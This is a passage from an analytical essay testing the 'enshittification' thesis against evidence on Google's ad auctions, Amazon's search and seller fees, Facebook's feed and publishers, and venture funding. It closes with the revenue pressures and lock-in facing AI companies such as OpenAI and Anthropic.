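The case against Google therefore does not show that the deal got worse for people who search, which is the test's first condition. Lock-in is also weaker than on a social network, because anyone can try another search engine in seconds. Most people stick with the default, but many of them would choose Google anyway.

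### What Google charged advertisers

The case is much stronger for advertisers. They bid for places on the results page, and Google ranks their ads by a score. According to the district court's opinion, the formula is roughly:

score = bid × predicted click rate − β

Here β adjusts for ads that might put people off clicking on ads in future. Suppose a shoe shop bids $10 a click and Google expects 20% of people to click on its ad. A rival bids $6 and Google expects 10% to click. Without β, the shop scores 2 and the rival scores 0.6. The shop pays about $3 a click, just enough to stay ahead, because 0.20 × $3 equals the rival's score of 0.6.

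Google then introduced "squashing", which artificially raised the runner-up's predicted click rate. If that rate rises from 10% to 15%, the runner-up scores 0.9 and the shop has to pay $4.50, which is 50% more for the same ad in the same position.

A Google executive testified that squashing was mainly meant to give smaller advertisers a chance. Mehta didn't accept this, because Google showed the same ads as before on about 95% of searches. Staff also judged squashing by whether it raised revenue, not by whether smaller advertisers did better.

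Google ran experiments to see how much more advertisers would pay. For six weeks in 2017, it sharply raised the price that 15% of advertisers paid to add extra text and links to an ad. Half of the initial revenue gain remained after advertisers had adjusted. In 2019 Google began occasionally swapping the top two ads at random, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of first place had to bid more. In tests before the launch, this raised the price of a click on the top ad by about 6% on computers and 5% on phones.

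Google's advertising staff had a growth target of about 20% a year. Revenue from its search site grew by 19% to 23% in eight of the nine years from 2010 to 2018, and by 30% in the other. When the staff thought they might miss the target, they declared a "Code Yellow" and prioritized launches that raised revenue. They raised ad prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. One internal document called a 10% increase "safe" for this reason. When Google asked advertisers about changes in their costs, 85% mainly blamed themselves, their competitors or the time of year.

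Advertisers also lost control over what they were buying. Before 2020, Google told them about every search that led to a click on their ads. It then hid the rarer searches, citing privacy, although some of its staff doubted that reason. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of keywords it could not see rose from 5% to 20%.

Google also widened the range of searches that could trigger each ad. When it started including misspellings, advertisers accounting for about a quarter of its ad revenue opted out. Google removed the ability to opt out in 2014. Advertisers can still list words they want to avoid, but that is harder when they can't see which searches they are paying for. Wider matching puts more bidders into each auction, which pushes up prices.

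Google argued that its ads had become more useful, so their prices had fallen once adjusted for quality. It pointed out that people clicked on about 10% of them in 2011 and more than 30% in 2021. Mehta thought the claim was possibly true but poorly supported, since the growth of online shopping and smartphones could also explain the extra clicks. The argument is also weak because advertisers pay for each click, so a higher click rate gives them more clicks without making each one worth more. Google would have needed to show that people who clicked had become more likely to buy.

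Google meets all four conditions in its treatment of advertisers, if the court's findings survive an appeal. Prices rose and advertisers had less control. Google chose the changes and profited from them. Advertisers had few alternatives, because Bing's audience was so small that they typically spent no more than 10% of their search text ad budgets on it.

### Where the Google case stands

Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision was much milder than the government wanted. Google avoided a forced sale of its Chrome browser, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. The final judgment lasts six years and, according to PPC Land, makes Google share some of its search data with rivals. Google may still pay companies such as Apple to carry its search engine.

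Both sides have appealed. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was best for their users, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government argues that Mehta should have properly considered whether a ban on the payments was necessary. It warns that "a competitive window may close" while Google keeps using monopoly profits against its rivals, MLex (2026) reports. Both have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

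Competition from AI may matter more than the remedies. In 2024 Mehta thought that AI would not fundamentally change search any time soon. On 29 October 2026, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 12%, the most in a day since it went public in 2004. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) linked the fall to fears of an AI-driven downward spiral. (It put the loss at half a billion dollars, but the correct figure is about half a trillion.)

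Alphabet's results do not show users leaving. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) reports that the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion, after growing 17% in the previous quarter, according to Alphabet's chief executive in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers paid for 8% more clicks than a year earlier and 4% more per click.

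Google blamed the slowdown partly on AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, which earns less than ordinary search. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told Marketplace that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise somebody else would. Chatbots may still be answering questions that people would once have typed into Google, since Google's total can grow while its share of all questions falls. But the October results are evidence that Google is earning less from some searches, not that its users have left. If Shah is right, competition has pushed Google to give up some revenue for a service that users prefer, which is the reverse of enshittification.

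### Amazon's search results

Doctorow often says that the first result in an Amazon search costs 29% more than the best match, which is on average 17 places further down. He popularised these figures in late 2023 while discussing academic work on Amazon's prices.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as the best match. Two phone chargers may look equivalent to a researcher, but one may arrive days later or break more often. Amazon knows how many buyers return each product, but outsiders mostly don't. An average for one set of searches is also weak evidence about other searches. The figures are a reason to scroll down before buying, but they don't prove that Amazon's search declined, because they compare results at only one time.

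In *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin of The Markup, a news organisation, analysed 3,492 popular product searches. Amazon often put its own brands, and products sold only on Amazon, above competitors with better ratings and more reviews. Knowing only whether a product belonged to this group, they could correctly predict seven times out of ten whether it would come first.

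Amazon said it did not favour its own brands in search results, and that the labelled spots for them at the top of the page were "merchandising" rather than results. Shoppers see the same page whatever Amazon calls those spots. The study was also limited because Jeffries and Yin couldn't see sales or returns, and a product with thousands of reviews may have been on sale for longer.

The best evidence about Amazon's intentions is still only alleged. In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued the company for monopolisation, in a case separate from the one about Prime. They claim that Amazon filled its search results with irrelevant ads that its own staff called "defects". One internal example was an ad for buck urine, which hunters use to attract deer, in a search for water bottles. According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of these ads because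 they earned more than Amazon lost in sales.

Amazon says the FTC's case is wrong on the facts and the law. Its general counsel, David Zapolsky, argued that the disputed practices have brought shoppers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. The trial had not yet started in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. By then American regulators had tried three times to break up large technology companies and had lost each time.

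If the FTC proves its claim about irrelevant ads, Amazon's search page will easily meet the second and third conditions, because the company will have knowingly chosen worse results for profit. The first condition is harder to meet, since a shopper who scrolls past more ads may also get a parcel in one day instead of five. Prices are hard to judge too. Surveys often find that Amazon is cheaper than other online shops, but the FTC says Amazon hides the offers of sellers who charge less elsewhere, which leads them to raise their prices on other sites to match. In that case, being cheaper than other shops would not mean Amazon's prices were low. Amazon replies that no good shop would promote a product that customers can buy for less elsewhere.

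### Amazon's sellers

Independent sellers pay Amazon a much larger share of their revenue than they used to. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, estimated in *Amazon's Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* that Amazon's cut of their American sales rose from 19% in 2014 to 45% in the first half of 2023. That cut includes fees for commission, advertising, storage and delivery. Amazon's advertising revenue, much of it from sellers and brands competing for places in search results, rose from $31.2 billion in 2021 to $56.2 billion in 2024.

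Some of the increase in Amazon's cut is payment for work that sellers once did themselves. Suppose a seller charges $20 for a lamp. In 2014 she pays Amazon $3 in commission and spends $5 on shipping, which leaves her $12. By 2023 she pays Amazon $3 in commission, $4.50 to store and deliver the lamp, and $1.50 for ads. Amazon's cut has tripled from $3 to $9, but she keeps only $1 less, because she saves 50 cents on delivery, which offsets part of the $1.50 she spends on ads.

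Amazon's advertising is the most worrying part. If ten lamp sellers all start paying for ads, they may be listed in the same order as before, each with less money. Amazon calls the ads optional, but no seller can safely stop paying while the others continue.

The delivery fees are less clear evidence of enshittification. Amazon's warehouses are fast and reliable, and many sellers would freely choose them at the current price. But the FTC alleges that sellers practically have to use Amazon's delivery to get the Prime badge, which attracts Amazon's best customers. Amazon's treatment of sellers is therefore probably a case of enshittification, but the rise in fees from 19% to 45% overstates how much worse their deal has become.

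### Facebook's feed

On Facebook, other content gradually displaced posts from friends, as Doctorow says. The company has not published a simple data series on ad load, so revenue is a rough guide. Its finance chief, David Wehner, told investors in 2016 that showing more ads had been an important source of growth but would matter less after mid-2017. In the United States and Canada, revenue per user rose from $19.81 in the last quarter of 2016 to $68.44 in the last quarter of 2023. Higher prices per ad can account for some of that increase without making the service worse for users. In the experiment described earlier, people who saw Facebook's normal ads valued the service about as much as people who saw almost no ads.

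Facebook changed the content of its feed several times, and not always in ways that raised revenue, at least in the short run. In January 2018 it announced that it would show fewer posts from publishers and more that led to conversations between friends. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

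In documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, Facebook's researchers warned that the new feed rewarded angry posts because those posts attracted comments. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to adopt some proposed fixes because he feared that people would interact less. Facebook said it had changed the feed to strengthen relationships and had worked to reduce the change's harmful effects.

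More recently, Facebook has filled the feed with videos from strangers, which software picks to suit each user. This may make Facebook worse for people who joined to keep up with relatives and better for those who enjoy the videos. The shift made Facebook a different product, but it doesn't show that the product got worse for most users.

### What publishers lost

Publishers and other businesses have a clearer complaint, because they spent years persuading people to follow them on Facebook and then found that few followers saw their posts. In *Facebook Zero* (2014), the marketing agency Ogilvy examined more than 100 brands' pages. A typical post reached 12% of a page's followers in October 2013 and 6% in February 2014. For pages with more than half a million followers, the figure was 2%.

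Brian Boland, then a Facebook executive, denied that the company was trying to make more money. He said that about 1,500 posts could appear each time a typical person opened Facebook, which showed around 300 of them. His explanation is plausible up to a point, because if people follow twice as many pages and read no more than before, the average page will reach half the share of its followers that it did before. But Facebook was also selling businesses a way to reach followers who no longer saw their posts, so it gained from the problem whether or not it had caused it.

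Publishers' traffic from Facebook was just as unreliable. Slate, an online magazine, reported that visits from Facebook fell by 87%, from 28 million in January 2017 to less than 4 million in May 2018. LittleThings, a site that published cheerful stories, closed in early 2018 and blamed the new feed for cutting its unpaid traffic by about three-quarters. Across 792 news and media sites tracked by the analytics company Chartbeat, visits from Facebook fell by 58% between March 2018 and March 2024.

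Facebook had also given publishers and advertisers bad information. In 2016 it admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, by leaving out anyone who watched for less than three seconds. Advertisers who sued claimed that the figures were much more inflated than Facebook had said. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $40 million to settle. Several publishers had meanwhile laid off writers to make more videos, though they also had other reasons, including higher prices for video ads.

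Meta, as the company is now called, says that news makes up less than 3% of what people see on Facebook and that publishers post there because they benefit. Both claims may be true. Publishers had no right to keep the free traffic they had received for years, and many users probably preferred a feed with less news. But the test depends on whether Facebook gained by cutting the traffic. It clearly gained when businesses paid to reach their own followers. It is less clear that it gained from sending fewer readers to Slate, except that people who don't click on an article stay on Facebook. Facebook's treatment of brands therefore fits the definition of enshittification better than its treatment of news sites does.

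### The ruling for Meta

In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, claiming that it had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta was currently a monopoly, and he found that the agency had not done so. He did not decide whether Meta had been one in the past.

The case depended on which companies Meta competes with. The FTC counted only apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as the only large rival. Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market, because Meta's apps had become so similar to them. Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

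He also had evidence of what people do when an app is unavailable. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in 2021, people turned to apps including TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users went to Facebook and Instagram. In an experiment by John List, an economist hired by Meta, people paid to spend less time on Meta's apps spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

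The FTC argued that more ads, weak privacy and unhappy users showed that Meta could let quality fall without losing customers. Judge Boasberg did not accept this as proof of monopoly power. He thought that Meta had changed its apps largely because it had to compete with TikTok, and that people were watching strangers' videos because they liked them.

The ruling only partly weakens the claim that Facebook's users have nowhere else to go, because its evidence is about how people spend spare time. A parent can watch videos on TikTok instead of Facebook, but won't find the school's parents' group there. People can also spend hours on an app that they would pay to have everyone quit, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with students on Instagram and TikTok. Competition for attention may even have made things worse for people who wanted a feed of their friends' posts, since Meta had to compete for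 TikTok's audience.

The FTC has appealed. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has urged the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

### Long after the venture money

All three companies took venture funding, but the best-documented cases of extraction came years later.

| Company | First venture round | Stock market listing | Period of the best evidence |
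|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1996 | 1997 | 2014–2023, seller fees and ads |
| Google | 1999 | 2004 | 2017–2020, text-ad prices |
| Facebook | 2005 | 2012 | 2013–2014, reach of brands' pages |

These periods began 18 years after the first venture round for both Amazon and Google, and eight years after it for Facebook. By then all three companies were public, and their early venture investors had been able to sell their shares. Google's staff were trying to meet an annual revenue target rather than reach an exit.

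None of the three has died, or looks close to it. Facebook passed 3 billion monthly users in 2023, five years after LittleThings closed.

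## Is venture funding the cause?

Google, Amazon and Facebook did most of their best-documented squeezing after their venture investors could have sold their shares, so those investors' need for an exit can't be the direct cause in these cases. Venture funding may still make decline more likely. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether venture-backed services treat users worse than similar services with other owners. The closest studies cover fraud, app takeovers and private equity buyouts, and they suggest that ownership matters most where customers can't easily judge a service or leave it.

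### Investor pressure or lost restraint?

One explanation is that investors who need an enormous exit push companies to extract more value from users. Caitlin Petre, who teaches media studies at Rutgers, and the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky make a version of this argument in a study summarised by the university. They argue that developers act on investors' signals and often ignore users' needs. Investors keep up the pressure as a company matures, but their expectations change. A fund might want more users in a startup's third year and more revenue per user in its seventh.

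Doctorow thinks the motive was always there. In Pluralistic's *Enshittification isn't caused by venture capital* (2025), he argues that companies only do harmful things that pay, and that more of them pay now because the penalties have weakened. In his 2024 essay, Doctorow lists four restraints that used to protect users:

1. Competition meant that unhappy customers could go to a rival. Regulators then let companies merge with or buy their rivals.
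2. Regulation threatened companies that cheated people. A handful of large companies can agree on what to lobby for, and they have the profits to pay for it.
3. Users could help themselves by blocking ads or buying another firm's ink cartridges. Copyright and similar laws now let companies stop much of this.
4. Skilled workers were scarce enough to refuse to make a product worse. Technology companies then laid off about 260,000 people in 2023 and more than 150,000 in 2024.

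Self-help, such as installing an ad blocker, can restrain a company even if few people use it. Suppose a website could earn an extra 10 cents a month per user from a more intrusive ad. If the ad annoys 5% of users enough to install an ad blocker, and the site had been earning $3 a month from each of them, it loses an average of 15 cents a month per user, more than the ad brings in. In an app, where Doctorow says the law prevents people from making ad blockers, the same ad would be profitable.

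Krugman agrees about the motive, but in his model a company starts squeezing its users once its network is as large as it wants, even if the restraints on it haven't weakened. He thinks this happens more often than it used to because the internet has made network effects more common.

### The argument from Facebook

Doctorow's best argument against blaming venture funding is that Facebook had greedy investors while it was still good, so something else must explain why it got worse. The venture firm Accel invested in 2005, when the site was barely a year old. Mark Zuckerberg ran Facebook when people enjoyed it and still runs it now. Roger McNamee, a technology investor, told PBS that part of the site's early appeal was that it let people control their own privacy settings. Doctorow points to the loss of competition as the cause of the decline. When unhappy Facebook users started moving to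 Instagram, Zuckerberg bought it.

Facebook's early funding doesn't rule out investor pressure, because the same investors may want growth first and more ads once growth slows. Zuckerberg's voting power is better evidence against it. He has held a majority of the votes since before the company listed, so outside investors could not outvote him. He and many of his staff still had a financial interest in the share price, because his fortune was in the shares and they received part of their pay in them.

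Some of the restraints Doctorow describes also weakened at times that don't fit Facebook's decline well. Brands' pages lost much of their reach on Facebook in 2013 and 2014, when programmers were in great demand, and the mass layoffs came almost a decade later. The main American law against breaking digital locks dates from 1998, six years before Facebook existed, although it matters more now that people use apps instead of websites. Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 fits much better.

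Doctorow's account still gives investors a role. In early 2025 he wrote that Bluesky, a venture-backed social network, was in danger because its 20 million or so users had no independent server to move to, and that its venture investors were not the problem. But he added that those investors could replace the managers with people willing to exploit the users. In that scenario, the investors bring about exploitation that lock-in makes possible. The technology writer Molly White had read another of his pieces on Bluesky as blaming venture capital itself.

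### What evidence would separate the two?

The best evidence would come from similar services with different owners, or from one service before and after it changed hands. Suppose a researcher follows several hundred services for ten years and finds that the following shares of them got worse for users. (The figures are invented.)

| | Users can easily leave | Users are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed | 10% | 60% |
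| Other owners | 10% | 30% |

The two rows differ, as do the two columns, so funding and restraint both matter in this example. Venture funding doubles the risk when users can't leave but makes no difference when they can.

Even with such data, the researcher could get the effect of funding wrong in either direction. Venture investors look for companies that could dominate a market, which are also the companies most able to lock users in. If the researcher ignored lock-in, venture funding would look worse than it is. But venture money also pays for the cheap rides and rapid expansion that create lock-in, and comparing only services with equally locked-in users would leave out that part of its effect.

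Comparing one service before and after a change of owner avoids some of these problems. But companies often change owners just as their growth slows, when the old owners might have raised prices anyway.

### Venture backing and fraud

The nearest evidence on how venture-backed companies behave concerns lying to investors. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, compared American companies that had just gone public, because they all faced the same disclosure rules and similar scrutiny. Between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a shareholder class action over their conduct within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of the others, excluding cases that courts dismissed. After the researchers adjusted for industry, year, size and earlier growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the average rate for all companies. The gap was statistically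 significant only from 2013 onwards.

Venture investors might have picked the sort of company that attracts lawsuits. To check, the researchers used the amount of venture money invested in a company's home state around the time it started, which affects its chance of getting funded but may have little to do with its honesty. Venture-backed companies still faced more lawsuits. This check is useful but not decisive, because states with plenty of venture capital may also have a different business culture. Shareholders also tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price, and such falls may be more common at companies that went public amid high expectations.

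The victims were mostly investors. Investors were harmed in 89% of the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the general public in only 6.5%. The public was harmed in 22% of the criminal cases. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the researchers point to Theranos, whose false claims about its blood tests misled patients and doctors as well as investors.

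Startups with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled the board or shared control. This seems to contradict the investor-pressure explanation, but it doesn't show that investor control protects users. Investors have a strong reason to prevent fraud, because they are its usual victims, but no such reason to prevent a profitable dark pattern.

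Other results fit the idea of pressure better. Dyck and colleagues found more fraud at companies with higher valuations, and at those that had raised more of their money on terms that gave investors back more than they had put in before anyone else was paid. Suppose the investor who put $200 million into Attic, the invented marketplace, had the right to take $400 million first. In a $500 million sale, the founders and staff would share $100 million instead of $300 million. Because a decent sale would be worth much less to them, they would be more tempted to exaggerate in the hope of a far bigger one. The findings are correlations, and the founders who accepted such terms may already have been in trouble.

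Venture-backed companies also appear to have better financial controls. Among 694 companies that went public in the United States between 2002 and 2018, those with venture backing were less likely to report serious weaknesses in their controls in the three years after going public. This is compatible with the fraud results, partly because much of that period came before the gap in lawsuits appeared. It is also poor evidence about how companies treat users, since a company can accurately record the money it makes from people who forgot to cancel.

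### What happens when an app changes hands

Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, identified 54 apps that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft acquired between 2015 and 2019. The buyers shut down half of them. The acquired apps became free but asked for more permissions to see sensitive information such as location, contacts or browsing history.

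WhatsApp changed in a similar way after Facebook bought it in 2014. As a venture-backed startup, it carried no ads and charged many of its users $1 a year. Its venture investors made a fortune even though the company had barely tried to earn money from its users. Facebook dropped the charge in January 2016, and in April WhatsApp finished encrypting everyone's messages, which improved privacy. But that August it said it would start sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook.

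Affeldt and Kesler don't claim that the acquisitions caused the changes in the apps. Free apps generally ask for more personal data than paid ones, so users may have given up some privacy instead of paying a small amount. Competing apps also became more likely to ask for sensitive permissions over the same period, which suggests a wider trend. The apps that the buyers shut down had tended to be less intrusive, so the surviving apps are not typical of those the five companies bought.

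The effect on rivals is more relevant to Doctorow's theory. Before an acquisition, there was a 69% chance that a competing app had been updated in the previous three months. Afterwards the chance was 2.8 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other differences, and fewer new apps entered the market. This is consistent with his claim that buying startups weakens competition. But the researchers found no effect on competing apps' prices or requests for data, so the rivals didn't start treating their users worse, at least in the short run.

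### Lessons from private equity

Private equity buyouts provide more evidence on how investor ownership affects customers, though they are an imperfect guide to venture capital. Both kinds of fund have to sell their investments within a limited time, but buyout funds take control of mature companies, often with borrowed money, while venture funds tend to buy minority stakes in young ones.

Strömberg and Thomann (2026) reviewed the research in *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* and found that the effect on customers depends on the market. Restaurants ran better after buyouts and served more people. For-profit colleges owned by private equity charged more, left students deeper in debt and had worse educational results. Nursing homes owned by private equity had higher death rates on average, but they hired more nurses and gave better care where they faced competition and families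 could see public quality ratings.

Shoppers also did reasonably well after private equity buyouts. *Is Private Equity Good for Consumers* matched weekly sales of nearly two million products with buyouts of 145 companies between 2006 and 2014. *Barbarians at the Store* (2019), a related paper, reports that after a buyout a company's products reached 25% more stores, while its competitors raised their prices by less than half a percent. Shoppers who dislike a new owner's products can buy another brand the next week.

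These findings support Doctorow's argument about restraint, because owners with similar deadlines behaved well where customers could compare and switch and badly where they couldn't. But the findings also suggest that the owner matters. After private equity buyouts, colleges charged higher fees and had poorer results, and they did worse than other for-profit colleges, which presumably wanted profits too.

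The need to sell within a few years is less clearly to blame. Strömberg and Thomann found little support for the common belief that it makes private equity owners sacrifice a company's future. Buyers pay for the profits they expect after the sale, so an owner who ruins the business gets a lower price. This gives some protection to customers who would leave if the service got worse, but much less to those who can't leave, because a buyer will also pay for the profits from exploiting them.

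### Couchsurfing, Etsy and Kickstarter

Couchsurfing, which helps travellers find strangers who will host them for free, looks like a clear case of investors spoiling a community. It launched in 2004 as a non-profit, and volunteers wrote much of its software. After the American tax authorities refused to treat it as a charity, it became a company in 2011 and raised $7.6 million from Benchmark and another investor, followed by $15 million in 2012. In May 2020 it started charging members in many countries $2.39 a month or $14.29 a year. Those who didn't pay lost access to their own profiles and messages, and no member could transfer their references to another site.

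The paywall came nine years after the first investment and a couple of months into a pandemic that had stopped most travel. A charity with the same bills would also have needed money, though it might have asked for donations. Locking people out of their own messages is harder to excuse than the price. The case is consistent with investor pressure, but also with an organisation that had run out of other ways to pay its staff.

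Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, kept its commission at 3.5% while it was a venture-backed private company. It went public in 2015. Two years later, after a hedge fund publicly demanded changes, the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Etsy raised the commission to 5% in 2018, when it also began applying it to postage, and to 6.5% in 2022. On a $40 necklace with $5 postage, Etsy's commission went from $1.40 to $2.93.

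The number of Etsy buyers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, helped by the pandemic, so many sellers may have earned more despite the higher commission. Stock market investors were the most visible source of pressure to raise revenue. But Fred Wilson, the venture capitalist who had endorsed Graham's essay on growth, had been on Etsy's board for years and became its chairman in the 2017 shake-up.

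Wilson's firm, Union Square Ventures, also invested in the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which has stayed much closer to its original terms. Kickstarter took 5% of the money raised by successful projects when it launched in 2009, and still did in 2025. Its founders said they didn't want to sell it or take it public. The contrast with Etsy suggests that going public may matter more than venture funding. But an artist can choose a different crowdfunding site for each project, while an Etsy shop that moves loses its reviews, so Etsy could also worsen its terms with less risk of losing users.

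### Craigslist, Wikipedia and Rightmove

Craigslist doesn't fit the lost-restraint explanation well. The classified ads site began in 1995 as Craig Newmark's email list and grew without venture funding. It had strong network effects and, for years, few serious rivals in many American cities. Yet most of its listings are still free and it carries no banner ads. If every company took as much as it could, Craigslist would have taken far more, but Newmark and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled it and chose not to. Even eBay, which owned more than a quarter of the shares for a time, couldn't make them change their approach.

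Craigslist's owners did not show the same restraint toward people who tried to improve the service. In 2012 the company sued PadMapper, a site that put Craigslist apartment listings on a map. Doctorow would recognise this as an attack on self-help. The owners were defending a service that was free and had few ads, but was also dated.

Wikipedia also has no venture investors and no ads, but it is a poor test of the effect of ownership because its users can leave unusually easily. Anyone may copy its articles and software and start a rival encyclopedia. Many of the Spanish-language volunteers did so in 2002, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would start running ads. Wikipedia's non-profit owner has less reason to exploit people than Facebook's shareholders do, but exploiting them would also be harder.

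A service can squeeze its customers without venture funding. Four established British property and financial companies founded Rightmove, a property listings website, in 2000, and it went public in 2006. By its own figures, the average estate agent or housebuilder paid it about £680 a month in 2014 and about £1,520 in 2024, an increase far above inflation. Roughly 70% of its revenue is operating profit. Agents say they can't leave because buyers look there. Some of the increase pays for extra features that agents chose, and people searching for a home still use the site for free. Even so, in its treatment of agents, Rightmove fits Doctorow's account of Facebook and its advertisers more closely than most venture-backed companies do.

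These six services can show that venture funding is neither necessary for decline nor certain to produce it, but not how much it raises the risk, because they were chosen for their known outcomes. Lists of famous failures have the same defect. Suppose 90 of the 100 largest online services took venture money, and half of the services in each group, funded and unfunded, got worse. A list of the 50 that got worse would include 45 venture-backed services, even though the funding had made no difference.

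In a fairer study, researchers would choose the services before looking at how they turned out. For instance, they could start with every online marketplace that reached a million users by 2010, including those that later failed, and record each one's fees, ads and owners year by year.

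## Are AI companies under the same pressure?

The leading AI companies need revenue more urgently than Google or Facebook did at the same age, but so far their customers have found it easier to leave. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. He called user numbers "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). He also told staff to plan around six months rather than two years.

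OpenAI will now find it harder to justify improving the free version of ChatGPT in ways that don't soon earn money. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the memo, Brockman also asked staff to resist pressures that got in the way of OpenAI's mission. The memo is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT has got worse.

### What the companies earn and owe

The figures below are for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its results in a stock market filing, while OpenAI's figures come from press reports.

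| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | planned for 2027 |

The adjusted margins leave out staff pay in shares, among other things. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) notes that the revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

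Anthropic would have made a profit without $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, but it mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due.

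These commitments create a pressure that Attic, the invented marketplace, never faced. Attic's investors were disappointed when it missed its growth target, but if Anthropic misses one, it will still owe its suppliers much of the money. The company wrote in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay them.

OpenAI has less revenue and much larger losses. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. At the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as in September and nearly 20% below target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites reports that customers were unimpressed by OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic had meanwhile raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever.

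*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. That total includes business plans, so comparing it with the 50 million paying consumers OpenAI reported in February overstates the growth. Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue. The remaining revenue is less than $21 a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has a reason to seek more, including from ads.

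### Why a chatbot is not another Facebook

Showing someone another Facebook post costs almost nothing, while every chatbot answer uses expensive computing. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and each answer costs 2 cents. A subscriber who asks 300 questions a month costs the company $6, leaving $14. A subscriber who asks 2,000 costs $40, so the company loses $20. If it sends half of that subscriber's questions to a model that costs a tenth as much, its loss shrinks to $2.

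A company that sells flat subscriptions therefore has a reason to limit its heaviest users or give them answers that cost less to produce, whereas a social network wants people to stay as long as possible. A company that charges by the *token*, the word fragment AI companies use to measure text, is instead tempted to make answers longer than necessary, because it earns more from them.

Serving customers now takes up a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion. By those figures, the share fell from about 88% to 15%. The cost of serving customers is therefore a weaker reason to raise prices than it was in 2025, though Anthropic spent another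 $9.7 billion on computing to develop new models and has to recover that too.

Network effects between users are also weak. Unlike leaving Facebook, leaving ChatGPT doesn't mean losing contacts or persuading them to switch too. Many businesses already use several models. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their companies used five or more.

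*Open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run, limit prices further. If several companies can host the same model, none can charge much more than the model costs to run. A company with a better private model can charge extra only for the difference in quality. Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

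Competition led Anthropic to cut prices on new models and discount contracts, which reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. These low prices may not last. In Farrell and Klemperer's two-period example, firms offer the deepest early discounts when they expect to lock customers in.

### What could lock people in

A chatbot that remembers its user's job, family and half-finished projects gives better answers than one without these details. A user who switches to a rival has to supply them again. But much of this memory is plain text, which is easy to copy. Anthropic has offered users a way to import their memories from other chatbots: they ask the old chatbot to write out what it has stored about them, then paste in the reply. This is a simpler version of the bot that Facebook once gave to people leaving MySpace.

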